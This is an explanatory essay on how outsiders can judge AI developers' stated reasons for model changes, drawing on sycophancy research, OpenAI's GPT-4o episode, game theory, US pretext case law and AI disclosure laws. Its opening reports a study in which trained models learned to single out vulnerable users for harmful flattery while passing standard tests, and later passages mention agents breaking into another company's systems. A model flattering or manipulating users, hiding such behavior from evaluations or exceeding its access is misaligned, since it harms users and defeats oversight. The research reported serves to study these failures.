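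When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from details about their lives and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Such targeting would be very hard to detect in a before-and-after test. If a model flattered 10% of users and an update made it flatter everyone in a vulnerable 2%, the overall rate would rise to just under 12%. Detecting that increase would take more than 3,800 prompts per version, unless the researchers knew which users to simulate. Williams and colleagues also found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

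These results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. They also make the fault look more foreseeable, since the experiment was public by November 2024. However, Williams and colleagues rewarded their model only for approval, whereas OpenAI combined the thumbs signal with other signals. Mixing safety training into the experiment reduced the harmful behavior only a little, which suggests that other signals may not always restrain flattery. Still, a much larger model trained on real clicks could respond differently.

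*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. A preference model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and this one sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. Optimizing more strongly for its scores made the language model's feedback on users' arguments more flattering. But when the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, two other kinds of sycophancy became less common: changing an answer to suit the user's opinion, and repeating the user's mistakes. So a developer that blames "user feedback" for sycophancy should specify what kind of feedback it used and what kind of sycophancy increased.

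*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work often left it unclear whether the reward signal, the training algorithm or both were responsible. It traces how biased comparisons shape the reward that a model learns from them, and how that reward leads to more agreement in the finished model. It also proposes a change to training that stops agreement from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. Removing a claimed cause is a useful complement to adding it. If flattery still increases without the supposed cause, something else must also be contributing.

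### Testing a motive

Evidence that a model improved does not establish why the company changed it. Kirgis and colleagues note that GPT-5's improvement followed a period of intense criticism and major lawsuits, and take this as a sign that companies' policy choices can influence such behavior. They seem right, but a company that cared about its users and one that only feared being sued would both have made the change. A researcher who had tested several models told 404 Media that Anthropic and OpenAI had "put real effort" into reducing these harms, but either motive could explain that effort.

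A better test uses a case where the two motives would lead to different conduct. In the earlier example, a developer shortens its chatbot's answers and says that users prefer them short. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so shorter answers save the developer money. API customers usually pay for the amount of text they receive, so shorter answers reduce the developer's revenue. If the developer believes its stated reason, it should be willing to shorten answers for both groups. If it shortens them only for subscribers, cost becomes the more likely motive. The test works only if both groups want similar things, and API customers might have told the developer that they like long answers.

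OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it in the API, so outsiders can compare the two cases. If OpenAI had acted only on the danger that officials reportedly cited in private, it might have removed the model from both. The published reason, that few people still chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT, fits the decision somewhat better. But OpenAI might also have thought that people in distress were much more likely to use ChatGPT than the API, in which case the danger would justify removing the model only from ChatGPT.

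Outsiders can also check whether a change lasts once the company has a commercial reason to reverse it. If OpenAI had reduced delusional and flattering answers only to quiet its critics, the competitive pressure behind Turley's Code Orange would have given it a good reason to let those answers return. But GPT-5.2 still did well when Nicholls and colleagues tested it on December 16, five days after its release, so at least this part of the improvement had lasted.

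It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by keeping the improvement. Nicholls and colleagues scored warmth separately from risk, and the GPT-4o they tested was one of the riskiest of the five models but also the least warm. If a model can be warm while resisting a user's delusions, OpenAI may not have had to choose between safety and popularity. The lawsuits also gave OpenAI a financial reason to keep the improvement.

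Outsiders can also learn from changes in a company's explanation, though these changes are easy to misread. OpenAI's second account of the sycophancy update differed from its first mainly because it added details, several of them embarrassing, as one would expect from a company that was still investigating. It would look worse if a company abandoned a reason when outsiders disproved it and immediately offered another for the same decision. For example, a developer might say that users prefer short answers and then, when a survey finds that they don't, say that short answers are safer. Internal documents and testimony could show whether anyone had mentioned safety before the survey.

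For any of these tests, outsiders should write down what each motive predicts before looking at what the company did. Large developers have so many incentives that a critic can nearly always find one that fits afterward, and a defender can nearly always find a good intention that fits too.

### How much should a statement count?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and an insincere speaker could make it as easily as a sincere one. A sentence in a release note is usually cheap talk. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and the two want somewhat different things.

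Suppose an update's benefit to users is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the developer knows the value. Users want to rely on the new model exactly as much as the benefit justifies, but the developer wants them to rely on it 0.1 more than that. If users believed whatever number the developer announced, the developer would always add 0.1, so users can't take exact numbers at face value.

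The developer can still credibly say whether the benefit is above or below 0.3. Users then rely on the model at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A developer whose true benefit is exactly 0.3 would like them to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It does better by saying "below" if the benefit is smaller and "above" if it is larger. Users can believe this vague message because a lie would move their reliance further from what the developer wants than the truth would. If the developer wanted users to overrely by 0.25 or more, even this message would not be credible, and users would learn nothing from its statements.

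Cheap talk is more informative when the speaker and listener have similar interests. A developer therefore deserves more trust when it explains a bug that hurts it as much as its users than when it explains why a profitable change is good for users.

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a particular statement should change their mind. Suppose a company reduces its model's flattery and says it did so to protect users. For simplicity, assume that a sincere company is also right about its own motive, and that the outsider initially considers sincerity and insincerity equally likely. The probabilities below are invented.

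| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Belief in sincerity afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it acted to protect users | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Then keeps the change although it loses subscribers | 0.70 | 0.20 | 80% |

A sincere company would almost certainly give this reason (a probability of 0.95), but an insincere one probably would too (0.85), because it sounds good. A sincere company is only 1.12 times as likely to give it, so even odds that the company is sincere rise to just 1.12 to 1, or 53%. A sincere company is 3.5 times as likely to keep the change while losing subscribers, so that evidence raises the odds to about 3.9 to 1 (1.12 times 3.5), or 80%.

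If the company had reversed the change instead, the outsider's belief would have fallen to about 30%. Some belief would remain because, in this example, even a sincere company reverses the change 30% of the time, perhaps when it can no longer afford the loss. The starting belief also matters. Someone who initially put the chance of sincerity at only 20% would end at 49% after seeing the same statement and the same costly conduct.

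A costly action is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less willing to take it. Suppose the less flattering model costs the company $20 million a year in lost subscriptions but reduces its expected legal losses by $30 million. An insincere company would then have a financial reason to keep it. If this raised the probability that an insincere company would keep the change from 0.2 to 0.6, an outsider's final belief that the company is sincere would be only 57%. Outsiders can often estimate the lost subscriptions but rarely the legal savings, so they are likely to overestimate what the company gave up.

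A company may also accept a loss now to earn trust it can use later. A developer preparing to sell shares or hoping to avoid strict regulation might keep an unpopular safeguard for a year, then abandon it after the sale or the vote on regulation. During that year, it would look the same as a company that believed in the safeguard. Outsiders could learn more by repeating their tests after the sale or vote, when the safeguard still costs money but earns less goodwill.

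## How do courts and disclosure laws test a stated reason?

A court can order a company to hand over the messages, meeting notes and rejected proposals that outside researchers never see. American judges have compared records like these with organizations' public reasons for decades. Most of the cases involve government agencies, employers and company directors, whose legal duties make their reasons matter. A developer that changes a chatbot's personality has few such duties, so outsiders often can't sue over the change, though they can still use the judges' methods.

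### Reasons that come too late

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed the Securities and Exchange Commission's refusal to let a company's managers convert preferred shares they had bought during its reorganization. The commission based the refusal on fairness rules that courts had developed for people in positions of trust, and the Court decided that those rules didn't forbid the purchases. The commission's lawyers offered another justification, but the Court wouldn't consider it because the commission hadn't relied on it when it made its decision. The commission then reached the same result, gave the new reason itself, and won in 1947.

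An agency must therefore defend the reason it gave at the time or make a new decision, which can reach the same result for a better reason. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security moved to end DACA, a program that protected from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. The department said the program was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memo with further reasons but chose not to make a new decision. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that she could therefore only elaborate on the original reasons, and it dismissed most of her memo as "post hoc rationalization". According to Lawfare, the rule means that an agency should give its reasons fully the first time instead of adjusting them to suit later lawsuits.

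Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule should bar only arguments that lawyers invent in court, and that Nielsen was entitled to explain her own department's policy. His objection has some force if the aim is to find out why an organization acted, because a later explanation can be more honest than the original one. The majority's rule holds agencies to the reasons they gave at the time. An outsider who applied it strictly to the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have to ignore both of OpenAI's explanations, because the company published them after the release. One was a postmortem in which OpenAI volunteered that some testers had had doubts.

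### The census question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He wrote that the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed detailed citizenship data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaign groups sued. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, government experts predicted that many immigrants would refuse to take part and that the census would miss about 6.5 million people.

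The government gave the court the materials Ross had supposedly considered, including the Justice Department's letter. Soon afterward Ross added a memo admitting that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and that his department had asked whether Justice would request it. The plaintiffs argued the file must be incomplete, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

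The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) describes what those pages and the later testimony revealed. Ross began working to reinstate the question about a week after he took office, and nothing suggested he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the act. Commerce staff later suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the letter requesting the question. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

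One majority of the Court held that the evidence supported Ross's choice to ask the question, since he had weighed the value of better data against the risk that fewer people would respond. A different majority held that he still had to reconsider, because the evidence indicated that the reason he gave was not his real one. Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows that Chief Justice John Roberts was the only justice in both majorities.

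Roberts wrote that officials may take office with preferences, look for support from other agencies and have reasons they don't mention. He found no single step improper, but was persuaded by the whole sequence and by Ross having given only one reason. If Ross had written that he had long wanted the question and that the Voting Rights Act was a further benefit, he might well have won.

Ross's stated reason would probably have failed the but-for test, but that alone wouldn't have made it a pretext. His staff had gone looking for a reason after he had made up his mind, and that was what counted against him.

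Justice Clarence Thomas dissented from this part of the ruling, joined by two other justices. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted a stated reason that was otherwise adequate. Justice Samuel Alito thought judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were his real ones. Thomas also feared that opponents of any policy would now allege pretext and demand the agency's files. This fear is reasonable, since almost every important decision has critics who suspect its motives. The majority tried to limit the problem by allowing inquiries into motive only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". It also thought the trial judge had ordered testimony too soon and should first have asked only for the missing documents.

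No court established why Ross wanted the question. The trial judge concluded that Ross's reasons were unknown but unrelated to the Voting Rights Act. The administration dropped the question in July 2019, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) expected this to make the remaining lawsuits moot.

An outsider with a developer's files could look for the same signs. When OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question, it wrote that users prefer faster responses. If its messages showed that managers had chosen the reduction first, asked staff to find a justification, and ignored other ways of making answers faster, the explanation would look contrived even if users do prefer speed. No published evidence suggests that this happened.

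### Employers who change their story

American judges have the most practice with pretext in employment cases. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), an aircraft maker refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, after he had taken part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. The Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

1. The applicant shows that he belonged to a racial minority, was qualified, and was turned down while the employer went on looking for people with similar qualifications.
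2. The employer states a legitimate reason for turning him down. It doesn't have to prove at this stage that the reason was the real one.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that the stated reason was a pretext for discrimination.

For the third step, the Court recommended checking whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious. If it had, the protest was probably not the whole explanation. Comparing how OpenAI treated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and in the API follows the same logic.

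In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court held that an employer's giving different justifications at different times for not hiring someone was itself evidence of pretext. But an employer may have had both reasons from the start, or may have learned more between explanations, as OpenAI apparently had by its second account of the GPT-4o update.

Disproving an employer's stated reason doesn't always win a discrimination case. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons for demoting and then firing Melvin Hicks, but thought the motive might have been personal dislike rather than race. The Supreme Court held that the judge was free to rule for the employer. Similarly, a false release note is some evidence that an AI company had a hidden motive, but critics sometimes overlook that it may not be the motive they suspected.

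Many federal courts also accept an employer's stated reason when it rests on an honest mistake. A manager who fires someone for a theft that never happened has still given her real reason if she believed the theft happened. This rule only partly reflects how people make decisions, because they can also be honestly wrong about whether their stated reason is why they acted.

### Directors who hide a motive

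*Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991) is the case closest to a company publicly explaining its own decision. A bank's parent company wanted to buy out the bank's minority shareholders in a merger at $42 a share. The bank's directors asked these shareholders for their votes and wrote that the board had approved the merger because it gave them a high value for their shares. Doris Sandberg, a shareholder, claimed that the directors didn't believe this and had agreed to the merger because they thought they would otherwise lose their seats.

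The Supreme Court accepted that a stated reason can be a false statement of fact. When directors give shareholders a reason, they make one claim about their own motives and another about the subject, in this case the value of the bank's shares. Minutes and the directors' own statements may reveal their motives, and the bank's assets and earnings can be used to check the value. Some evidence put it above $60 a share.

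But the Court held that a hidden motive isn't enough by itself. The statement must also mislead people about its subject. If $42 had been a high price, Sandberg would have had no claim under this law even if the directors had cared only about their seats. The Court didn't want lawsuits based entirely on a director's "unclean heart". Sandberg lost anyway, because the parent company controlled enough votes to approve the merger without the minority.

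This rule, if applied to a chatbot, would miss the pretext that is hardest for outsiders to detect. If the company that shortened its chatbot's answers to save money said it did so because users prefer short ones, and users did prefer them, a claim modeled on Sandberg's would fail. Under the census ruling, by contrast, a contrived reason doesn't save an agency's decision, even if the reason is a good one.

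| Whose reason? | What a challenger has to show | Would it cover a chatbot update? |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency's | The explanation given at the time was inadequate or, in rare cases, contrived | No, because a private company made the decision |
| An employer's | The stated reason concealed an illegal one, such as race | No, though it covers how a developer treats its staff |
| Directors' seeking shareholders' votes | They misstated their reason and misled shareholders about its subject | Only if they used the explanation to seek votes |

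Ross lost because federal law required him to explain his decision. A private developer can make its chatbot warmer without giving a reason, and it can legally do so to gain subscribers. Fraud law may apply if the developer volunteers a false explanation. Companies that sell shares to the public also must not mislead investors about anything important to them. A sentence about tone in a release note would rarely be important enough, but a false account of why a company retired a very popular model might be.

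### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers to give reasons for one kind of change. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and comply with it. If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". These duties apply to developers that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

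The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act doesn't define a material modification. The act doesn't define a justification either. In ordinary English, a justification is a consideration that supports a decision, whether or not it led to the decision. A developer that weakened its framework to keep up with a competitor could publish a decent technical argument that nobody had considered at the time, and this would arguably count as "a justification". The 30 days also give the developer time to write one after the decision. Courts reviewing a federal agency, by contrast, would want the reasons the agency had when it acted.

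The ban on false statements partly closes this gap. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a developer relaxes a safeguard and writes that new tests showed the old version was unnecessary. If the executives knew of no such tests, they lacked good faith. If the employee who wrote the justification misremembered the results and nobody checked them, good faith alone wouldn't protect the company, because a careless statement may be unreasonable. This standard is stricter than the one many courts apply to an employer's honest mistake.

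The outcome is less clear if the tests were real but the executives never looked at them. The justification would describe the safeguard accurately but mislead readers about how the decision was made. A court would have to decide whether that false impression concerned the developer's "management of catastrophic risk" and whether it was material. I think it would often be material, because a reader who knew that the executives had ignored the tests would trust their next decision less. But the law's wording also allows the opposite answer.

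Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large, and much less for OpenAI or Anthropic. Damage to a company's reputation might matter more.

The act has little relevance to an ordinary change in a model's personality. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that flatters many people separately doesn't meet this definition, even if it harms some of them badly.

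Frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The report must include things like the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to explain why the developer changed the model. If SB 53 had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI might have had to publish a report on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it wouldn't have had to give its reasons for releasing the update.

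A developer may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

### Europe, New York and consumer protection

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes somewhat closer to a duty to record reasons. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, a signatory that updates its safety framework must log how and why it did so. Signatories give the EU's AI Office the framework, its updates, and a report on each model. The report includes a specification of how the model should behave, which might list the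 principles it should follow.

These reports are useful to a regulator, but the public may see only summaries. They concern systemic risks, so a minor change of tone probably wouldn't require a new explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 and can formally request documents, which could include internal records not written for publication. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request.

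New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's SB 53 in requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Like SB 53, the act concerns severe risks and doesn't require a company to explain why its chatbot has become friendlier.

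Consumer-protection law covers far more statements, because it isn't limited to catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A false explanation can therefore be deceptive even if the company believed it, and a deliberate lie about a motive may not count as deceptive if it wouldn't have affected consumers' choices. A user deciding whether to keep a subscription probably cares whether answers got worse, and perhaps cares less about which executive wanted to save money. Someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support might care a great deal whether the company made it warmer for her benefit or to get her to use it more.

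States have similar laws and are using them against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California sued on November 16 over the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". The state also claims that OpenAI had assured people that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

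In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident. These pending cases test whether OpenAI's products and procedures were as safe as it claimed. A court could decide that without finding out why OpenAI changed any model.

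### Getting at internal records

Private plaintiffs usually get a company's records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Plaintiffs can request messages and test reports and question executives under oath. A judge may also let them use evidence from another case. In May 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to give authors and news organizations three executives' testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026). Lawyers with testimony from both cases can check whether an executive explained the same decision differently in each.

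Plaintiffs also benefit when a company can't choose which records to hand over. In the same copyright litigation, news organizations asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that two judges rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with users' identifying details removed. A plaintiff investigating a model update could similarly argue for seeing all the A/B results, since the favorable ones alone wouldn't show what the executives had to weigh.

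Conversations reveal little about a company's motives, and these conversations may never become public because a protective order limits what the parties can do with them. Records can also disappear. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organizations suing OpenAI asked a judge to punish it over allegations, not court findings, that it deleted conversations and hid for two years that it had tools for searching them.

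The legal advice a company received is especially hard for plaintiffs to obtain, because the law generally protects its confidential communications with its lawyers. If a lawyer had advised OpenAI not to mention harm when it retired GPT-4o, the advice would be good evidence of why the announcement didn't mention harm, but plaintiffs would probably never see it. Legal motives are therefore harder to find than commercial ones, which product managers discuss in ordinary messages.

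State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, as 42 states did when they subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. They can do this before they have enough evidence to win a case, and they can compare records from several companies. But they may keep their findings confidential or settle without publishing them. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

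Employees can tell investigators which records to ask for. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. A developer that gives a false justification for weakening its framework could be violating the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

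SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team who thought ChatGPT was too flattering probably wouldn't qualify on that basis. California's general whistleblower law might still protect someone who reported a legal violation to the authorities. SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, but most of what outsiders know about the GPT-4o decision came from employees who spoke to the New York Times.

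SB 53 applies a version of the but-for test when employees claim retaliation. The employee first has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company, which holds the records, must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Under the *McDonnell Douglas* steps, by contrast, the employee has to prove that the employer's reason was a pretext. No current law applies a rule like SB 53's to model updates. Under such a rule, if someone showed that daily return rates had contributed to the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI could have to prove that it would have released the model without them.

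### What the ChatGPT lawsuits have disclosed

In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge ordered the coordination of the lawsuits that accuse ChatGPT of causing psychological harm (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts twelve cases. The plaintiffs' request for coordination discussed eight of them, five of which allege wrongful death, including the deaths of two teenagers. According to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, the court found that the cases raise common questions and are complex enough to handle together. The decision makes it easier to share evidence but does not address the merits of the claims. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group filed four more suits in October and expects them to join the coordinated cases.

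The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had a "sycophantic design" and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough safety testing, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In an amended complaint of October 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, also allege that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm before his death in order to keep users engaged. OpenAI's published rules can show that the wording changed, but not that engagement was the reason.

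The state attorneys general make a similar inference in their complaints. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Large passages are identical across the complaints, so eight states making the claim hardly amounts to eight independent pieces of evidence.

As of mid-November 2026, the coordinated cases don't appear to have produced a ruling on the merits or made public any internal document explaining why OpenAI changed a model's behavior. OpenAI may have given the plaintiffs such documents confidentially, and the cases could end without making them public. A similar suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes.

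Even a trial might not settle the question of motive. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which could take it outside the law on defective products. If the court rejects that argument, the plaintiffs can try to prove that the design was unreasonably dangerous, which doesn't require proving why OpenAI chose it. The company's reasons would matter more if the plaintiffs sought punitive damages, for which California requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud. The plaintiffs would then need evidence of what OpenAI's decision-makers knew and intended when they approved the model.

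## Why might a reason bind a developer that did not mean it?

The reason a developer publishes for changing a model may affect what it does next, even if no court learns the real reason. Suppose a developer withdraws a flattering update to reduce its legal risk but says it did so because flattery can harm users. A year later, it has a new version that also flatters users and would attract more subscribers. If the earlier announcement makes the developer less likely to release this version, the stated reason has bound it, even though that reason played no part in the original decision.

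Some scholars of law, politics and history think published reasons often bind even those who did not mean them. Others think organizations publish fine principles largely so that they can keep ignoring them.

### A reason covers more than one case

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the simplest argument in "Giving Reasons" (1995). He observed that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a developer says, "We are withdrawing this update because it flatters people in ways that can harm them," it names a feature that other updates could share. The developer implies that this feature counts against any update that has it, since otherwise it's hard to see why it counted against this one. Schauer concluded that giving a reason commits the speaker to decide similar cases the same way, unless something else outweighs the reason.

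The developer could therefore still release its new version, but it would have to defend the decision, perhaps by arguing that the flattery is milder this time or that much better medical answers make up for it. If it had withdrawn the first update without explanation, nobody could accuse it of inconsistency.

A pretext commits a company as much as a sincere reason does, because this argument doesn't depend on what the speaker believed. But a company can ignore a commitment, and nobody can overrule a release note the way a higher court can reverse a judge who reasons badly. Even for judges, the effect of giving reasons is uncertain. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, write that people expect written reasons to make judges think harder and follow legal norms more strictly, but that earlier studies had examined judges' biases and not whether giving reasons discourages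 certain departures from formal rules.

Schauer also saw that giving a general reason is risky, because nobody can foresee every case it will cover, so a decision-maker might prefer to give none. A developer whose release note mentions only "improved response style" has committed itself to almost nothing.

### Why hypocrites have to compromise

The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". In a public debate, people who want something for selfish reasons usually have to defend it by appealing to the common interest. Elster argued that they often have to change what they propose as well as how they describe it.

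A speaker who does not mean her stated reason still faces pressure to be consistent with it. She looks bad if she abandons a principle she relied on last month as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Her argument also loses credibility if it matches her interests too neatly, so she may have to give something up.

A developer might want longer conversations because they keep people subscribed, but argue in public that lonely people benefit from a companion who is always available. Because it gave lonely people's welfare as its reason, the developer would find it hard to dismiss good evidence that very long conversations leave them worse off. If its plan would also maximize usage, critics would point that out. The developer might therefore add reminders to take breaks and let users turn down the companion's warmth, which would reduce usage somewhat but make the plan better for users than the one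 it wanted.

Elster studied constitution-making, including at the 1787 Federal Convention in Philadelphia, which met in secret, and the French Constituent Assembly, which debated in public. Publicity encourages appeals to the common interest, but it also makes people reluctant to back down. James Madison later defended the secrecy at Philadelphia by saying that delegates who had committed themselves publicly would have felt obliged to stick to their positions. A published reason can bind a developer to a mistake in the same way. A developer that has publicly blamed a fault on one reward signal may resist later evidence that something else caused it.

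Unlike delegates to an assembly, who need other people's votes, a developer can release an update without anyone's consent. Elster's argument therefore applies better when the developer wants something from its audience, such as a government contract or lighter regulation.

### Bolingbroke has to look like a patriot

The historian Lewis Namier thought politicians' professed ideals were mostly cant. Skinner (2012), in *Moral principles and social change*, finds two claims in this view. The first is that politicians use principles to make their conduct look moral and rational. The second is that the principles therefore play no part in causing that conduct, so historians can leave them out when explaining it.

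In a 1974 essay on Viscount Bolingbroke, Quentin Skinner had already argued that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Bolingbroke led a campaign against Robert Walpole's government in the 1720s and 1730s. He may only have wanted power, but he needed a respectable justification because many people regarded organized opposition to the king's ministers as close to disloyalty. He and his allies presented themselves as patriots defending liberty against a government that kept an army in peacetime and rewarded members of Parliament with paid offices. Walpole's own party, the Whigs, had long professed the same principles, so it couldn't easily reject them.

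Once Bolingbroke had claimed this motive, he had to act as someone who really had it would. He had to attack the army and the paid offices in particular, because they violated the principles he professed. Those principles therefore help to explain which policies he opposed, even if he never believed in them.

Skinner's argument also suggests a limit on how far a hypocrite can stretch a principle. Words such as "patriot" have accepted meanings, so people who want to justify their plans with them must partly fit the plans to the words. A developer that professes to care about "user wellbeing" can probably make the phrase cover a warm tone, but would have much more trouble making it cover praising someone for stopping psychiatric medication.

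For outsiders, this means that exposing a pretext explains only the decision it concealed. The same false reason may have influenced several decisions since.

### How the EU talked itself into enlargement

The best-developed empirical case comes from international politics. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) asks why the European Union agreed to admit Central and Eastern European countries when most of its members had reasons not to.

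In the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany among the EU's twelve members wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. Poorer members expected to lose farm payments and regional aid to the newcomers, which together had 44% as much farmland as the EU but only 3% as much economic output. If the EU kept its spending policies, its budget would have to grow by an estimated one-fifth to two-thirds. France also feared that enlargement would shift power toward Germany.

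The applicants had little to bargain with. The EU accounted for 40% to 65% of most applicants' trade, while they accounted for no more than about 5% of its members' external trade on average. At first they got the terms one would expect from such a weak position. The agreements of December 1991 associated them with the Community but protected western producers of food, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the goods in which the applicants could compete. The agreements described membership as the applicants' goal but not as the Community's.

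Yet in June 1993 the members agreed that the associated countries would join, and in March 1998 they opened detailed negotiations with five of them. Schimmelfennig attributes the change to "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on a community's norms. Since the 1950s the Community had described itself as a union for all of democratic Europe. During the Cold War it didn't have to act on this claim for the countries behind the Iron Curtain, because they couldn't apply. After 1989 they could, and they quoted the old speeches to the members. Hungarian officials pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons despite economic problems. Margaret Thatcher, who also hoped that a larger Community would be a looser one, said members couldn't call these countries part of Europe and then claim that "our European Community Club is so exclusive that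 we won't admit them".

The reluctant governments still wanted what they had wanted before, but Schimmelfennig finds that they stopped opposing enlargement openly, because open opposition would have meant rejecting the principles on which their own membership rested. According to a memoir by one of President François Mitterrand's advisers, Mitterrand felt morally awkward about holding out. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining, but it continued to obstruct any commitment by the Community. Hungary's prime minister then announced, "I have confidence in the French President's word", which made the obstruction more embarrassing.

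Small steps increased the pressure. The European Commission, which drafts the Community's proposals, exceeded its instructions by stating in the association agreements that these would help the applicants join, and no member formally objected. Each such step was too minor to fight over publicly, but it made a later refusal look more inconsistent.

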